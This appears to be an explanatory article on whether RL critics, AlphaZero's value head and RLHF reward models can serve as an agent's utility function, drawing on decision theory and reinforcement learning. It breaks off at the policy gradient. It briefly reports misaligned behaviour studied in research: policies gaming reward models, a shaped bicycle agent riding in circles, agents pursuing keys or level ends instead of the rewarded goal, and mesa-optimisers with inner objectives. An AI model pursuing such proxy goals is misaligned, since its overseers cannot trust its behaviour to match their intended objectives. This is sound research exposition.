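# Can Critics, Value Heads and Reward Models Serve as a Trained Agent's Utility Function?

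## What are critics, value heads and reward models?

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent with one picks the action with the highest expected utility. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe choice under uncertainty. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to do what people want, have borrowed the idea to define success. In the simplest definition, a system is aligned if its utility function matches the person's.

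The plainest definition of alignment in terms of utility functions is in *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of trust between people and autonomous machines. It writes $U_A(a,s)$ for the utility the machine assigns to action $a$ in state $s$ and $U_H(a,s)$ for the utility the person assigns, and counts the machine's values as aligned when the two are approximately equivalent. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a stronger claim, that an AI should have the same utility function as humanity, and notes that the person who made it partly conceded the point by accepting a compatible one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) defines alignment without mathematics, calling agent A maximally aligned with agent B if A's only desire is to see B's desires satisfied.

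Not everyone accepts this framing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating human preferences as basic, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) suggests that people who use the word "alignment" often disagree about what they are trying to align. Anyone who does want to compare a human's utility function with a machine's must first find the machine's. A theorist can simply assume the human's, as *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) does with a function $U$ over states of the world. The machine's has to be identified inside an actual system, where no part is labeled as a utility function.

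Some older programs were easier to inspect. The version of the chess program Stockfish that won the 2016 computer championship scored each position with a weighted sum of hand-written features, such as the material on the board, the safety of the king and trapped pieces. Anyone could read the weights to see which positions it rated highly. The largest version of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained on internet text, has 175 billion weights, and no engineer chose any of them to represent a goal.

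Some trained systems, however, contain a network that outputs a score, or were trained with one. The usual candidates for a utility function are the critic, the value head and the reward model. All three come from reinforcement learning, so its terms need defining first.

### Reinforcement learning on a small grid

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, gives the example of an agent in a five-by-five grid. At each step the agent moves one cell north, south, east or west. Trying to move off the edge leaves it in place and loses it a point. Any move from one particular cell in the top row earns 10 points and puts the agent in the bottom row, and any move from another top-row cell earns 5 points and puts it two rows down. All other moves earn nothing.

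The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent acts. For each state $s$ (here, each cell), it assigns a probability $\pi(a|s)$ to every available action $a$. Sutton and Barto call it the core of the agent, because the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour. In their example, the policy makes all directions equally likely in every cell.

The *reward* is the number that arrives after each step, in this case 10, 5, 0 or −1. The *return* from time $t$ is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

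$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. On the grid it is 0.9, so 10 points earned on the fourth move from now add 7.29 to the return.

The *value function* $V$ gives the return to expect, on average, from a state:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

Under the random policy, the ten-point cell has a value of 8.8. This is less than its 10-point reward because the agent then lands in the bottom row, where random moves often bump it into the edge. The five-point cell has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its reward, because the agent then lands in a cell with a positive value. The centre cell has a value of 0.7.

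The superscript $\pi$ matters because a value is a forecast of how well one particular way of acting will do from a given state. The random walker's value for the centre cell is 0.7. An agent that heads straight for the ten-point cell, collects, and walks back up for more would earn 10 points on its fourth move from the centre and again on every fifth move after that. With discounting, this raises the value of the centre cell to about 17.8, though the grid and its rewards are the same.

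The *action-value function* $Q$ makes the same forecast with the first action fixed in advance:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\,]$$

Under the random policy, the neighbours of the centre cell have values of 2.3 to the north, 0.7 to the west, 0.4 to the east and −0.4 to the south. None of these moves earns an immediate reward, so each $Q$ is 0.9 times the neighbour's value, which gives 2.07, 0.63, 0.36 and −0.36. Their average rounds to 0.7, the value of the centre cell. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course, gives the general relation that $V$ is the average of $Q$ over the actions the policy might take.

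The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the two:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Going north from the centre has an advantage of about 1.4, and going south has an advantage of about −1. A positive advantage means that an action does better than the policy's average in that state. Training algorithms use this comparison to improve the policy.

Sutton and Barto describe rewards as primary and values as secondary, since values are only predictions of reward. But they add that values matter most when making and evaluating decisions. A reader could easily infer from this that the value function is where an agent stores its goals.

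### The critic

With 25 cells, a table can hold every value. A robot or a video game has far more states than anyone could list, so engineers train a neural network to estimate the values instead. A *critic* is a learned estimate of $V$ or $Q$ that is used to train a policy, called the *actor*. The two learn together. O'Reilly's *Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C)*, a textbook chapter on one such method, describes the critic as providing the signal that reinforces the actor.

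In the simplest version, every step of experience produces one update to each network. The actor picks an action in state $s$, and the environment answers with a reward $R$ and a new state $s'$. The algorithm then computes an error

$$\delta = R + \gamma \hat{V}(s') - \hat{V}(s)$$

where $\hat{V}$ is the critic's estimate. The first two terms say how good things look after the step, and the last says how good they looked before it. The algorithm moves the critic's estimate for $s$ a little way towards $R + \gamma \hat{V}(s')$. It also adjusts the actor, making the chosen action more probable if $\delta$ is positive and less probable if $\delta$ is negative (the policy-gradient formula fixes by how much).

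Suppose a critic on the grid has learned the random policy's values and the actor steps north from the centre. Then $\delta$ is $0 + 0.9 \times 2.3 - 0.7$, or about 1.4. This is the advantage of going north, obtained without computing $Q$. The actor will now go north from there somewhat more often, so the policy is no longer random and the critic's values are slightly out of date. The critic has to keep updating them throughout training because its target is the future return under the *current* policy, which changes whenever the policy does.

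Sutton and Barto reserve the word "critic" for a value estimate used in bootstrapping, which means updating the value of one state from the estimated values of the states that follow. They do not count an estimate as a critic if the algorithm waits for the real return and only subtracts the estimate from it as a baseline, to make learning less noisy. Many practitioners use the word for both.

### The value head

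AlphaZero is a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, with no knowledge beyond the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single network with two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the board position and $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. The network outputs $\mathbf{p}$, a list of probabilities with one for each move, and $v$, a single number that estimates how the game will end. People call such outputs *heads* because they share the same inner layers, and $v$ comes from the value head. Both heads guide a tree search, which looks through possible continuations to choose a move.

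The program trains on its own games. When a game ends, the rules give a result $z$: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. For each position in the game, training reduces the squared error $(z - v)^2$, which moves $v$ towards the average result of games that pass through similar positions. Two other terms in the same formula move $\mathbf{p}$ towards the move probabilities found by the search and penalize large weights. Silver and colleagues trained for 700,000 steps on each kind of game, starting from random weights.

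In the language of the grid, a chess game is an episode in which every move earns nothing until the last. With no discounting, the return from any position is just the final result, so $v$ is an estimate of $V$ for the program playing itself. It compresses a good deal. A position that wins seven times in ten and loses the other three has an expected result of 0.4, and so does one that wins four times in ten and draws the rest. (AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, AlphaGo Zero, estimated the probability of winning. Silver and colleagues changed this to the expected result because chess and shogi have draws.)

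The number also applies only to one game. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, even though the two networks share the same design.

### The reward model

In chess, the reward can come from the rules, which determine who won. A developer who wants to apply reinforcement learning to a language model needs another source of reward, because no rule determines whether, for example, an explanation of compound interest is good. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the method used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

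First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model can already follow instructions to some extent, and it is used again later as the reference model.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The researchers used these pairs to train a *reward model*. They took the fine-tuned language model, removed its final layer (which turns internal activations into probabilities for the next word) and had the network output a single number instead. Its input is a prompt and a complete answer. Training pushes the winner's score above the loser's. The larger the gap between two answers' scores, the higher the predicted probability that a person would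 prefer the higher-scoring one.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model receives a prompt, writes an answer, and gets the reward model's score as its reward, which ends the episode. An algorithm called PPO then changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model also receives a small penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word) if its probabilities have moved away from those of the reference model. Without this penalty, it tends to drift towards answers that score well for bad reasons.

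A reward model predicts which of two answers a particular judge would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models picked the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for contractors whose rankings were used in training, and 69.6% of the time for held-out groups of contractors. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the contractors agreed with one another. The researchers describe the procedure as aligning the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and don't claim to have captured "human values" in general. Other developers have since used AI systems as the judge, which changes whose preferences the network learns from, but the network still predicts the judge's preference.

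### Two scores in one training run

Fine-tuning from human feedback involves a second scoring network, which people regularly mistake for the first. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which alternates between collecting a batch of the policy's behaviour and making several rounds of updates on that batch. PPO uses estimates of the advantage to determine which actions to encourage, and it needs a value function to compute those estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the policy and the value function can share one network, in which case the value function is a value head on the language model.

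Ouyang and colleagues initialised the value function from the reward model, so the two networks had the same weights at the start of reinforcement learning. This makes them easy to confuse. They chose a 6-billion-parameter reward model partly because training at 175 billion was unstable and so less suitable for "the value function during RL". That phrase could be misread as saying that the reward model itself served as the value function throughout training.

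The jobs are different all the same. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. The reward model scores the answer once it is complete and gives it, say, 1.2. The value function produces a number at every token along the way. When the model has written only "Sunlight contains", the value function estimates the score that the answer will end up with, less any penalties for drift still to come, given how this model tends to finish its sentences. If the model gets better at explaining, the estimate for those same two words should go up. The reward model's score for a given finished answer stays exactly where it was, because its weights do not change during this step. (Developers can collect new comparisons and train a fresh one for the next round.)

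In the grid, the reward model corresponds to the rule that gives 10 points for leaving the special cell. The value function corresponds to the numbers 8.8, 5.3 and 0.7, which are calculated from that rule and the way the agent moves. Neither network is needed to generate text after training.

### Why these scores attract interest

Like a utility function, each of these networks takes in a situation and outputs a number. The number is explicit, so researchers don't have to infer it from behaviour. They can also get a number for any input, for example by giving a value head a chess position that has never occurred, or a reward model an answer that no language model would write. This makes comparing a machine's utility with a person's look easy.

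The terminology encourages the idea that these networks could serve as an agent's utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists among the assumptions of the mainstream approach that preferences can be "represented as a utility or reward function", as if the two were interchangeable. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls an AI misaligned whenever it chooses its behaviour based on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans. To someone using that definition, a network called a "reward model" looks like the obvious thing to check. Whether it is the right thing to check depends on what a number inside an agent must do to count as the agent's utility, which the number's format alone cannot settle.

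| Score | Takes in | Puts out | Trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | A state, or a state and an action | Expected return under the current policy | Rewards, usually combined with its own estimates for later states |
| AlphaZero's value head | A board position | Expected result of the game, from −1 to +1 | Final results of self-play games |
| Reward model | A prompt and a complete answer | A score whose gaps predict which answer a judge prefers | Comparisons between answers to the same prompt |
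| PPO's value function in language-model fine-tuning | A prompt and the answer so far | Expected final score, less penalties still to come | Reward-model scores and penalties on the model's own answers |

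## What must a number inside an agent do to count as its utility?

Decision theorists use the word "utility" in two ways. Some treat a utility function as a summary of a person's choices, with no existence apart from them. Others think it measures something in the person's mind that leads to the choices. A critic or a reward model could fit one of these descriptions without fitting the other.

### Utility as a summary of choices

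John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to derive utilities from choices between lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone choosing a holiday destination prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ordering doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. We can find out by offering her a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusting the odds until she has no preference between the trip and the lottery. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

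The endpoints are arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok gets 4, and the new scale fits her choices just as well. Any two scales that fit the same choices over lotteries are related by

$$u' = a\,u + b, \quad a > 0$$

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a scale exists for any person whose preferences meet four conditions. She can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C (transitivity). If she ranks B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B (continuity). Mixing the same third lottery into two options doesn't change which one she prefers (independence). A person who meets all four conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, whether or not she has ever calculated it.

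The lottery method takes the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory instead derives them from a person's preferences between acts, where an act is a function from states of the world to consequences. If those preferences are consistent enough, they determine both her probabilities and her utilities.

Many economists go further and identify preference with choice, a position called revealed preference theory. Preferences are then automatically complete, because anyone who has to choose between two options ends up with one of them. On this view, a trained network has a utility function if its choices are consistent enough. Nobody needs to find the function inside the network, because an observer could work it out from those choices.

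### Utility as an inner cause

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists understand preference as a judgment that explains choices. Two people might take the bus to work every day, one because she likes it and the other because he has never heard of the train. Records of their journeys would look the same, but their choices would differ as soon as somebody mentioned the train, and their beliefs and desires would explain why.

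Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) applied this way of thinking to neural networks in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They considered whether training could produce a model that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through options for ones that do well by an objective represented inside it. They called this mesa-optimisation. If it occurs, the training process optimises a *base objective* and the trained model pursues a *mesa-objective*.

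In *Utility ≠ Reward*, Mikulik (2019) uses "utility" for the goal that a system pursues, and concludes that an agent's utility need not be its reward, if it has a utility at all. Evolution selected humans for replication, but most people care about things like family and legacy, which only correlate with it. Someone who cared about replication itself would be eager to donate sperm or eggs. A bottle cap pursues no goal, even though engineers have optimised its shape for a purpose.

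Mikulik supports this by pointing out that in reinforcement learning, a policy selects each action without using the reward, which arrives afterwards and serves only to adjust the policy. The reward function therefore can't be what guides the choice inside the agent. At most, a designer can hope that the policy has learned an accurate internal representation of it. This argument rules out identifying the agent's goal with the training signal, but it doesn't establish that a policy represents any goal. Mikulik acknowledges this, describing the idea of an internal goal as intuitively compelling but not yet precise.

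The essay proposes two ways to find out a system's goal. A researcher can treat the system as a black box and infer the goal from its decisions, or look inside and try to understand the algorithm that produces them. Mikulik prefers looking inside because it explains more, but most of the early progress came from studying behaviour.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that act competently in a new environment but earn little reward there, as if they were maximising some other reward. They call that other reward the agent's *behavioural objective*. To infer it, they start from a trajectory $\tau$, which is a record of the agent's states and actions, and apply Bayes' rule:

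$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

Here $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability that the agent pursues reward $R$, and $p(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would produce trajectory $\tau$. A common choice is to make $p(\tau \mid R)$ proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along the trajectory. The agent is then much more likely to produce a trajectory with high total reward than one with low total reward, but it can still make mistakes.

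The same calculation can provide evidence that a policy has no goal. Langosco and colleagues compare how well the trajectory fits a mixture of reward-seeking agents with how well it fits a mixture of "devices", policies that pursue no objective. They tested this in a small grid, with one candidate reward for each square the agent could reach. The calculated probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a policy that kept going to the goal's old location, and about 0.07 for one that got stuck when they moved its starting point. They acknowledge that the method doesn't scale well, because useful priors over objectives are hard to define and the computation quickly becomes intractable.

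A harder problem is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and every chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that pursued keys did nearly as well as one that pursued chests. An episode in which the agent collects three keys and opens three chests is worth three points on either hypothesis. The researchers then reversed the proportions. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it had no use for half of them. (They found a similar split in a game called CoinRun, where the agent ran to the end of the level and often skipped the coin.)

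Even unlimited observation of an agent's choices leaves its reward partly undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much. An observer who knows every optimal action in every state still can't tell whether all the rewards have been doubled, or whether the reward for an already suboptimal action has been lowered, because neither change affects which actions are optimal. An agent that makes mistakes in a known pattern reveals more, because it makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little. Yet some changes to the reward don't affect even this agent's behaviour. One of them, potential-based shaping, is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat $V$ as a utility.

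### Four conditions

Neither view of utility comes with a test for a number inside a neural network. Putting them together suggests four conditions, which are a synthesis rather than an established definition:

1. The number ranks outcomes. It is higher for outcomes that the agent would choose over others.
2. The number takes part in choosing. The agent selects actions by means of it, so a change in the number would change what the agent does.
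3. The number agrees with the agent's choices in new situations, including kinds of situation that did not occur in training.
4. The number is present in the deployed system, and not only in the equipment that developers used to train it.

Someone who regards utility as a summary of choices would drop the requirements that the number take part in choosing and be present in the deployed system, because an observer can keep such a summary outside the agent. On this view, a critic that developers deleted after training could still be the agent's utility function if it correctly described the agent's choices. Someone who regards utility as an inner cause would keep all four requirements, but might allow some mismatch between the number and the agent's choices, since people do not always act on what they want.

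Both sides need the number to match the agent's choices in new situations. In training, the number of keys an agent collects and the number of chests it opens both predict its choices fairly well, so a score that only has to match those choices could be either count.

A very small example shows that a value function $V$ doesn't clearly meet even the condition that looks easiest, ranking outcomes.

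### What a value function ranks

Take a maze with one key and one chest. Picking up the key earns 0. Opening the chest earns 1 and ends the episode. Waiting earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent picks up the key on its first step and opens the chest on its second. Once it holds the key, it is one step away from a reward of 1, so

$$V(\text{holding key}) = 1, \qquad V(\text{no key}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$$

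The key has value even though the agent never earns a reward for having it. That alone doesn't rule out treating $V$ as a utility. People value money for what they can buy with it, and decision theorists often assign expected utilities to such things.

A bigger problem is that $V$ is 0 once the chest is open, because the episode is over and no reward remains. If $V$ ranked outcomes, holding the key would be better than having opened the chest, and the agent should never open it. The agent opens it anyway because it receives the reward of 1 during that step.

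The other difficulty is that $V$ changes with the policy, as it did on the grid. Suppose further training goes wrong, and the agent now picks up the key and stands still. $V(\text{holding key})$ falls from 1 to 0, and $V(\text{no key})$ also falls to 0. The reward for opening a chest is still 1. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the utilities of outcomes don't change like this. For example, a person who becomes too ill to travel is less likely to see Cardiff, but seeing it has the same utility for her as before.

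The action-value function $Q$ does slightly better. $Q(\text{holding key}, \text{open})$ is still 1 after the change, because opening the chest is the first action. But $Q(\text{no key}, \text{pick up})$ falls from 0.9 to 0, because the policy chooses every action after the first.

### Getting the reward back out

Someone might accept that $V$ mixes rewards with a forecast of behaviour and try to remove the forecast. Along the agent's route, the value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging gives

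$$r = V(s) - \gamma V(s')$$

This correctly gives $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$ for picking up the key and $1 - 0.9 \times 0 = 1$ for opening the chest.

The formula fails for actions that the agent doesn't normally take. Waiting without the key leaves the agent in the same state, so the formula gives $0.9 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, although waiting earns nothing. The 0.09 is what the agent loses by wasting a step. Replacing $V(s)$ with $Q(s,a)$ fixes this, because $Q(\text{no key}, \text{wait})$ is 0.81, and subtracting $0.9 \times 0.9$ leaves 0.

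Either way, the calculation also requires information that a critic doesn't output. It uses the discount factor and the state that follows each action, and the version with $V$ also uses the action the policy takes.

If the result of an action depends on chance, even a perfect $Q$ and full knowledge of the environment do not determine the reward. Suppose a chest contains a gem half the time and is otherwise empty, and $Q$ for opening it is 1. The agent might earn 1 whether or not the chest has a gem, 2 for a gem and 0 for an empty chest, or 0 for a gem and 2 for an empty chest. The average is 1 in each case, so $Q$ is the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is exactly the ambiguity $Q$ leaves. It determines the average reward for each action in each state, but not how that reward depends on what happens next.

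If the agent is moved to a maze where every chest contains a gem, the three possible rewards for opening a chest become 1, 2 and 0, and the old $Q$ gives no reason to prefer any of them. Skalse and colleagues show that this is a general problem. When actions have different consequences in the new environment, then for any average reward, there is a reward function that fits the old $Q$ perfectly and implies that average in the new environment. (Their result assumes that the reward can depend on the state the agent lands in, as it does here.) A reward recovered from a critic is therefore least reliable in new situations, where a utility function would be most useful.

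Real critics' estimates also contain errors, and the subtraction can compound them. If each estimate in the original maze can be off by 0.05, the recovered reward for picking up the key could range from −0.095 to 0.095. That error can be larger than the 0.09 the agent loses by wasting a step there.

### The same behaviour with different values

Potential-based shaping can change $V$ almost arbitrarily without changing what the agent should do. It began as a solution to a problem with rewarding agents for progress. Engineers add these smaller rewards because an agent that earns a reward only at the end of a long task may take a very long time to find it by chance, but the added rewards can encourage the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for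 moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add the following to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

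$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

An agent that moves to a state with higher potential receives a bonus, and it pays the bonus back when it leaves. Leaving discounting aside, riding in a circle earns nothing. More generally, the extra rewards cancel along any path:

$$\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every course of action from $s_0$ loses the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, so the best one doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive constant, can make the wrong policy optimal.

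The values do change. For any policy, as Klassen shows,

$$V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s)$$

If $\Phi$ equals the optimal $V$, the new value of the optimal policy is 0 in every state. In the original maze, the potential is then 0.9 without the key, 1 with it and 0 after the chest is open. Picking up the key now earns $0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0.9 = 0$, and opening the chest earns $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. Waiting earns $-0.09$ without the key and $-0.1$ with it. The agent should still pick up the key and open the chest at once, but its value function no longer ranks any state above another.

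Klassen points out that a potential equal to the optimal value function would make learning easy, because the agent could immediately see how bad each mistake was. Designers therefore have a reason to approximate that function as closely as they can. In one of Klassen's grid worlds, every step carries a penalty of 1 and a move succeeds with a probability of 0.8. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives a rough estimate of the steps remaining, and the negative of this estimate makes a good potential.

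Other potentials put the states in the wrong order. Let the potential be 2 when the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. The agent then earns 1.8 for picking up the key and −1 for opening the chest, so $V(\text{no key})$ is still 0.9 but $V(\text{holding key})$ is −1. The best policy is still to pick up the key and open the chest, because an agent that kept the key would lose 0.2 at every step.

By von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard, $V$ therefore can't be a utility function over states. Two utility functions for the same preferences must satisfy $u' = au + b$ for some positive $a$ and constant $b$. No such $a$ and $b$ turn the original values of 0.9 and 1 into 0 and 0, or into 0.9 and −1.

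The return does meet the standard. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that chooses between lotteries over whole trajectories and has the return as its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Suppose every episode starts without the key and the potential equals the optimal $V$. The return then changes from 0.9 to 0 for going straight to the chest, from 0.81 to −0.09 for waiting one step first, and from 0 to −0.9 for waiting forever. Every return drops by 0.9, so the ranking and the gaps stay the same. The natural counterpart of a utility function in reinforcement learning is thus a function of everything that happens in an episode, whereas $V$ is only the average of the remaining return.

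Shaping also preserves the ranking of actions within a state, since each action's $Q$ drops by the same $\Phi(s)$. The agent can therefore use a critic that estimates $Q$ to choose between waiting and opening the chest now, but those estimates can't establish whether it is better off with the key than without it.

### Can Jeffrey's theory rescue V?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory that suits $V$ much better. Savage keeps acts, states and consequences separate and assigns utilities only to consequences. Jeffrey assigns both probabilities and utilities to propositions, which can describe anything at all: an act, a final outcome or a stage on the way to one. He calls the utility of a proposition its *desirability*. If $B_1, B_2, \dots$ are the different ways that things could turn out, the desirability of $A$ is

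$$\text{des}(A) = \sum_i P(B_i \mid A)\;\text{des}(A \wedge B_i)$$

This is an average over the ways $A$ could be true, weighted by how likely each is if $A$ is true.

Let $A$ be "the agent holds the key", and suppose that opening the chest has a desirability of 1 and not opening it has a desirability of 0. Then $\text{des}(A)$ is 1 if the agent is sure to open the chest and 0 if it is sure not to. $V(\text{holding key})$ took these two values before and after training went wrong, and Jeffrey's theory can make sense of both. A woman who knows that she never goes to the gym has little reason to want a membership, even if exercise would do her a lot of good.

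Jeffrey's theory thus removes two of the objections to $V$, that the key has value without earning a reward and that its value depends on what the agent will do. The theory has no special class of final outcomes, so it doesn't require separating the reward from the forecast.

It does not answer the complaint that $V$ ignores the past. The proposition "the agent has opened the chest" should be highly desirable, but $V$ is 0 in that state. A defender of $V$ can fix this by adding the rewards that the agent has already earned, discounted back to the start of the episode:

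$$D_t = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{t-1} R_t + \gamma^t V(s_t)$$

An agent that picks up the key immediately has a $D$ of 0.9, both then and after opening the chest. One that waits a step first has a $D$ of 0.81. Shaping with a potential equal to the optimal $V$ lowers all three values by 0.9, to 0, 0 and −0.09, so their order doesn't change. $D$ is a reasonable desirability function, but it needs a running record of rewards, which the critic doesn't keep. With this shaping, $D$ comes entirely from that record, because the shaped $V$ is 0 everywhere.

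Jeffrey's theory is less strict about scales, so the defender could instead hope that $V$ alone is good enough. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) mention in *Notes to Decision Theory* that preferences do not determine a single probability function in this theory, and that different pairs of probabilities and desirabilities can represent the same preferences. But every such pair must still preserve the order of preference. A desirability of 0 for every proposition would describe an agent with no preferences, which poorly fits an agent that reliably opens a chest when it could have waited.

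The value an agent places on something useful also depends on the agent's own beliefs. A treasure hunter values the key less as soon as someone tells her that the chest is empty. A critic's estimates change when training adjusts its weights or when its input changes in a way it has learned to interpret, and only the second can happen after training. A critic with fixed weights would therefore keep assigning a value of 1 to holding the key in a maze where the chest no longer opens, unless something in its input indicated the difference.

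In Jeffrey's theory, the beliefs and desirabilities belong to the agent that acts on them, but an actor and a critic may be separate networks with different expectations about what will happen. $V$ has the form of a desirability, which supports the claim that it meets the ranking condition, at least once someone supplies the missing rewards. But whether the actor chooses by $V$ depends on how the two networks are connected.

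### Critics with an attitude to risk

All of the calculations so far treat $V$ and $Q$ as accurate forecasts. Many algorithms for controlling simulated robots make their critics deliberately pessimistic. An ordinary critic overrates some actions by mistake, which teaches the actor to favour them, and the errors spread because the critic learns partly from its own estimates. Two widely used algorithms, TD3 and SAC, counter this by training two critics and using the lower of their estimates. This is the same as taking the average and subtracting half the gap:

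$$\min(Q_1, Q_2) = \frac{Q_1 + Q_2}{2} - \frac{|Q_1 - Q_2|}{2}$$

Suppose the two critics value opening a chest at 1.2 and 0.8, and both value pulling a lever at 0.9. The chest has the higher average, but its lower estimate is 0.8, so training pushes the actor towards the lever.

Nauman and Cygan (2025), in *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, interpret this as risk aversion in the economist's sense. They treat the critics' estimates as samples from a distribution of possible values and apply an exponential utility function to them:

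$$U(V) = -e^{2\beta V}, \quad \beta < 0$$

Someone with this utility function prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. The certain amount that is exactly as good as the gamble, called its certainty equivalent, is approximately

$$V^c \approx \text{mean} + \beta \times \text{variance}$$

Because $\beta$ is negative, disagreement between the critics lowers the score. An ordinary critic, with no pessimism, corresponds to a linear, risk-neutral utility function.

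The match is only approximate. Nauman and Cygan (2024) acknowledge in *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents*, an earlier version of the work, that their derivation produces a penalty based on the variance, whereas the algorithms use the standard deviation. This difference can change which option is chosen. The chest's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a variance of 0.04. With $\beta = -1$, the chest's certainty equivalent is about 0.96, which is higher than the lever's 0.9, but the lower-of-two rule picks the lever.

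Pessimistic critics penalise disagreement about the average rather than the risk in a lottery. That disagreement usually has more to do with their training than with chance in the environment. If a chest contains 2 points half the time and nothing otherwise, two accurate critics will both value it at 1, so there will be no penalty. A person who dislikes gambling would value it at less than 1 even if she knew the odds exactly.

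Pessimism also makes it harder to recover the reward. Since the critics learn from their own lowered estimates, the value of a state includes a discounted penalty for every later state where their estimates differ. SAC also adds a bonus for randomness in the policy to encourage exploration. Subtracting $\gamma V(s')$ from $V(s)$ would therefore give a mixture of the reward, the penalty and the bonus. Anyone who treated this mixture as the agent's utility would conclude that the agent has an aversion to certain states that isn't in the designer's reward function.

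Nauman and Cygan's own algorithm trains two actors with the same pair of critics. The pessimistic actor learns to maximise a low estimate of value, and they use it to train the critics and measure performance. The optimistic actor learns to maximise a high estimate and is used only to explore. With the chest and the lever, the pessimistic actor would tend towards the lever and the optimistic one towards the chest, although the critics' numbers are identical for both. An observer could not predict either choice from those numbers alone, and would also need to know how that actor's training rule treats disagreement between the critics.

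## Does training make the policy pursue what its critic values?

Whether a policy learns to choose actions according to its critic's estimates depends on the training algorithm. In some algorithms, the critic only makes learning less noisy, and the policy can learn to act well even if the critic's estimates are badly wrong. In others, the policy learns only from the critic. The policy gradient formula, which many of these algorithms use, explains the difference.

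### The policy gradient

Let $\theta$ be the weights of the policy network and $\tau$ a trajectory. Leaving out discounting, let $R(\tau)$ be the total reward along the trajectory and $p_\theta(\tau)$ the probability that the policy produces it. The expected return is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

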